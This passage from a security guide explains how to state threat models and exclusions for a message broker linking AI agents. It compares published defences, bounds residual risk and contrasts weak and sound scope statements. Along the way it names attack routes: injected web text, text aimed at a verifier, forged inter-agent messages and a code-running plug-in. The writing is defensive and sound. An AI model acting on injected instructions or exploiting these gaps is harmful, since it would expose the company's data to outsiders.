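Suppose the broker's documentation says only that "network attacks are out of scope". This could mean that TLS stops these attacks, that software on machine 2 can do nothing about a cut cable, that nobody has tested the broker on a hostile network, or that the company has accepted the risk. Each reason needs different support, so readers who can't tell which one applies don't know what to check.

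If another control handles the threat, the argument has to name that control, the people who run it and the part of the threat it covers. Those people should also confirm that they are responsible for that part. Otherwise the broker's developers might exclude hijacked agents, assuming the agents' developers deal with them, while the agents' developers exclude injected messages, assuming the broker screens them. Each document would look reasonable on its own, but nobody would be handling the threat. Rescorla and Korver guard against this by asking authors to specify the properties of the combined system.

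An argument that no defence at this layer could stop the attack has to show why the attack would succeed against any such defence. Showing that one defence failed a test isn't enough, since a better design might pass. The exclusion should cover only the cases the argument covers, so it has to name the machine and the attacker's level of access to it.

Leaving a threat out of a test gives no information about whether it is harmless or serious. The writer should say that nobody has tested the threat and limit the conclusion to what was tested, as with experiments that leave out the network.

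Someone with authority over the harm has to decide to accept a risk. The argument should record who decided, how much harm they expected and when they will review the decision. For example, the head of purchasing might accept occasional wrong prices in internal comparisons until the end of the year.

These reasons also stop applying at different times. A handover to another control may no longer hold when the other team changes its set-up. An argument that defence is impossible may no longer hold when separate accounts or new hardware put the defence out of the attacker's reach. An untested threat stays open until somebody tests it. An accepted risk needs a new decision if the possible harm grows, for example when agents that only compared prices start placing orders too.

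### How published work words its exclusions

The table compares four works from 2026.

| Source | What it leaves out | Reason given | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues (ChannelGuard) | Gradient-based attack search, attacks on the encoder or verifier, and denial of service | None in the threat model | Whether text that misleads the verifier counts as an attack on it, and where network and machine attackers stand |
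| Zha and Wang (self-spreading instructions) | Direct access to agents' files, changes to source code, ordinary software flaws, and tampering with a model's weights | The attack must work through language alone | Whether the proposed defence holds against someone who has one of these powers |
| Pirch and colleagues (agents as operating systems) | Control of the hardware, direct access to the host or its files, the web management interface, and attacks on the first pairing of a user with an agent | Different for each, as discussed below | Who secures the interface and the pairing in a real installation |
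| Reid and colleagues (Australian study) | Failures of single agents, and failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules | Other guides cover single agents. No reason for the second exclusion | Where a company should look for advice on dishonest employees |

ChannelGuard's exclusions are the hardest to interpret. The exclusion of gradient-based search is fairly clear, because this method uses a model's internal calculations to improve an attack text, and an attacker who can't see inside the model can't use it directly. The exclusion of attacks on the encoder and the verifier is less clear, because both are parts of the defence. The encoder turns sentences into the vectors that the check compares, and the verifier is a language model that scores each worker's output for safety five times. If a web page contains a sentence meant to make the verifier approve a harmful answer, this could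 be an excluded attack on the verifier or an ordinary prompt injection, which ChannelGuard is supposed to stop. The Common Criteria wouldn't let an author exclude this problem by assumption, because it concerns the behaviour of the product itself.

Leaving out denial of service also hides a drawback of the defence. ChannelGuard blocks a tool's whole output if one sentence looks suspicious, so an attacker could stop the research agent from reading the prices by adding such a sentence to the supplier's page. Without this check, the same sentence might have had no effect.

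Zha and Wang's limits on the attacker make their attack more impressive, since it succeeds without access to files or software flaws. The same limits weaken the result for their proposed defence, because someone who can exploit an ordinary bug might remove the labels it depends on. The attacker can't "directly" access the agents' files but can persuade an agent to change them, so that limit applies to the access the attacker starts with and not to what they gain.

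Pirch and colleagues explain more of their choices than the others do, which lets readers examine the reasoning. They leave out the web management interface because web security research already covers such interfaces thoroughly. Good methods therefore exist, but a particular agent's interface may not use them. They also assume that the first pairing is secure, because someone who impersonated a user at that stage would defeat every later protection. This is a good reason to protect the pairing, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

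The Australian study is the most helpful of the four about what it leaves out. It excludes failures of single agents but names several published guides that cover them.

### Adding up the risks

Some organisations want a number for the risk that remains. Let *H* be a particular harm within a year, such as an outsider receiving the company's invoices, and let *A*₁ to *A*ₙ be the assumptions. Harm can occur while all the assumptions hold, or after at least one has failed. The total probability is therefore at most

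P(*H*) ≤ P(*H*, given that all assumptions hold) + P(*A*₁ fails) + … + P(*A*ₙ fails)

The formula doesn't require the failures to be independent. If one intruder could break two assumptions at once, the sum counts that case twice, so the true figure is lower than the bound. The bound is also conservative because it counts every failed assumption as certain to cause harm.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.01 a year if both assumptions hold. The chance that a secret key leaks is 0.02, and the chance that an intruder gains administrator access to machine 2 is 0.005. The bound is then

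0.01 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.035, or 3.5% a year.

Even a perfect broker would only reduce the bound to 2.5%, because the rest comes from the assumptions. In this example, the company would gain more by protecting its keys than by improving the broker. If the calculation left out an assumption with a 10% chance of failing, the correct bound would be 13.5%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

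This method works best for accidents, such as a backup job that copies a key into a shared folder. It works less well for attacks, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 2 in 100 companies have left a key in a shared folder. A company that hasn't checked would estimate its risk as 0.02, but that figure reflects its uncertainty about its own folders. An attacker who searches for exposed keys will find the two companies where the assumption has already failed.

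The probabilities may also change in response to the defence. If a better broker makes injection harder, attackers who used to inject text may start stealing keys, and the old estimate for stolen keys would then be too low. The formula still holds, but it requires probabilities for the attackers the company will face after installing the broker, and nobody has measured those.

When attackers can choose their route, it is more useful to ask what the easiest one requires. Suppose an attacker could get the invoices by breaking the encryption for 10 million euros, bribing an administrator for 50,000, or editing a web page for 100 (these figures are also invented). Getting the invoices then costs 100 euros, and stronger encryption doesn't change that. The average of the three prices is meaningless because no sensible attacker would pay it.

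### A weak and a sound statement

A typical weak statement for the purchasing office might read:

> All messages between agents are signed and screened for prompt injection. Network attacks and compromised machines are out of scope.

The first sentence describes what the software does but not what it achieves. "Screened" may lead readers to think that no injected instruction gets through. The second sentence excludes too much. It rules out forged messages on the network, which the signatures stop, and an attacker on machine 1, against whom the broker's checks still work. It could also exclude an attack that starts with a web page and ends with control of a machine, which is in scope under the step-by-step method for tracing an attacker's gains.

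A sound statement for the same broker is longer:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property protected | The broker delivers a message only if someone able to use the named sender's key signed exactly that text for the current task, the broker hasn't delivered it before, and the route is on the permitted list. We make no claim that the text is true or free of injected instructions. |
| Attackers covered | People who start with the ability to edit web pages, dictate what the research agent says, control the connection between the machines, or act as administrator of machine 1. |
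| Attackers excluded | Anyone who starts with administrator access to machine 2, because they can rewrite the broker. We do not exclude someone who gains that access through a message. |
| Messages covered | Messages on all six permitted routes between the four agents. Tool results, tool descriptions, files and shared memory are not covered. |
| Handled elsewhere | The IT department's TLS set-up hides the text of messages between the machines, but not their size or timing. |
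| Not prevented | An attacker on the connection can delay or block messages. |
| Risk accepted | The head of purchasing accepts occasional wrong prices in internal comparisons until 31 December. This does not apply to orders. |

The assumptions need their own table, because each has to have an owner:

| Assumption | Who ensures it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| On machine 2, only the agent that owns a key can use it | IT department, with a separate account for each agent | One agent can send messages as another, so the list of routes no longer works. IT replaces the keys. |
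| Messages can reach the agents on machine 2 only through the broker | Developers who install the agents | An attacker can avoid all the checks. The company stops the agents until the developers close the gap. |
| No agent on machine 2 has a tool that runs code | Purchasing manager, who approves new tools | A message could give an attacker control of machine 2. The broker's developers treat this as in scope and investigate. |
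| Nobody outside IT has administrator access to machine 2 | IT department | The claim no longer holds. The company rebuilds the machine and relies on logs stored elsewhere to find out what happened. |

The broker also has to remember its message numbers after a restart. This isn't in the table because it concerns the broker's own behaviour, and under the Common Criteria rule the developers have to show it rather than assume it.

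To support this claim, the developers could send forged, altered, repeated and misrouted messages along every route before each release, and resend the repeated ones after a restart. The IT department could check accounts and permissions every month. If the developers also test the content check, they should use adaptive attacks and report the result separately, because the claim doesn't depend on that check. Each result should include the date and software version.

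The company should revise the statement when it adds an agent, a tool or a route, or when someone moves the broker or installs a gateway that decrypts traffic. It should also review the statement after a failed test, a leaked key or a published attack on a similar system.

Suppose the writing agent's developers install a plug-in for document templates that can run small programs. Under the weak statement, an attack through the plug-in ends with a compromised machine, so the broker's developers could dismiss a report of it. Under the sound statement, installing the plug-in breaks a listed assumption, so the company can see the problem before anyone attacks, and the purchasing manager should have stopped the installation or asked for a review.

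The sound statement still doesn't show that the invoices are safe from an injected instruction in a validly signed message. The company needs a second argument for that, such as the one about email addresses at the start of this section. If the company keeps the two arguments separate, a failure of the content check doesn't cast doubt on the list of addresses.

### Are exclusions just excuses?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of exclusions, because the person who writes one often isn't the one who suffers if the attack happens. A company can respond to a reported flaw by deciding after the fact that the attack was outside its threat model. It can also leave the work of defending against an attack to people who are unable to do it, which is what OX Security accused Anthropic of doing to the developers who use its toolkit.

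The Common Criteria don't fully solve this problem. The standard takes the author's list of threats as given, and states that the value of an evaluation depends heavily on the quality of that list and of the author's assumptions. An author could therefore pass an evaluation by assuming conditions that few customers can provide. Evaluators may object to unrealistic assumptions, but customers still have to compare the listed threats and assumptions with the conditions in their own office.

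If exclusions were banned, developers would probably make vaguer claims that nobody could test. It is more useful to have companies publish their exclusions before a sale, so that writing one can lose them customers. An exclusion that first appears in reply to a bug report deserves much less trust. The people who have to make sure an assumption holds should also agree to do so, and have the means.

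Stating what an attacker can do at the start makes excuses easier to spot. Anthropic replied that the calendar attack fell outside its threat model, but that reply alone didn't make clear whether the company excluded only people who already controlled a computer or also people who could merely send an invitation.

Another test is to remove every excluded attacker and see who is left. Suppose a vendor sells a broker that signs messages, and excludes network attacks, compromised machines and malicious agents. The only remaining attacker is someone who can place text where an agent will read it. Signatures don't stop that attacker, so the vendor has excluded everyone the product's main feature could stop.

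### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on securing AI agents is at an early stage. According to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on 12 January 2026, asking companies, academics and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely. The request doesn't impose any requirements. ExecutiveGov reports that the documents mention hijacking, backdoors and data poisoning among the risks.

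The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, covers agents in more detail. OWASP (2025) lists the ten main risks for applications that use agents. The seventh, ASI07, is insecure communication between agents, and OWASP says forged messages have already misdirected whole clusters of agents. Other entries cover unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to the next.

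Companies summarise ASI07 differently. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* attributes it to weak authentication or integrity checks, which signatures can fix. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* also includes messages that haven't been encrypted or "semantically validated", meaning that nothing has checked their content. A broker that only verifies signatures would address the risk in Microsoft's summary but not in Aikido's. A company that claims to cover ASI07 therefore still needs a threat model that states which attackers its claim covers, though it can use the OWASP list to check that it hasn't forgotten a kind of attack.

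The Australian study is the most helpful on who should ensure that each assumption holds. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they discuss, and describe the gap where nobody can. They don't prescribe particular controls, but they distinguish controls, which prevent failures or limit the resulting damage, from "assurance activities", which check whether those controls work. An organisation can also use the results of these checks as evidence in its security argument.

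The study distinguishes three levels of shared governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in the purchasing office, so the company can tell its IT department to make sure an assumption holds. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on common rules. If the supplier's own agent started sending quotes to the research agent under such rules, the company couldn't inspect the supplier's computers whenever it liked. To rely on an assumption about the supplier's keys, the company would need a contract and a way to find out if the supplier had broken it.

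In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The company might receive quotes from agents whose owners it can't identify. It could state the assumption that those owners protect their keys, but it couldn't hold anyone to it. The company should therefore design its purchasing so that a stolen key or a dishonest agent can't do much damage, such as by requiring a manager to confirm any new supplier before the first payment.
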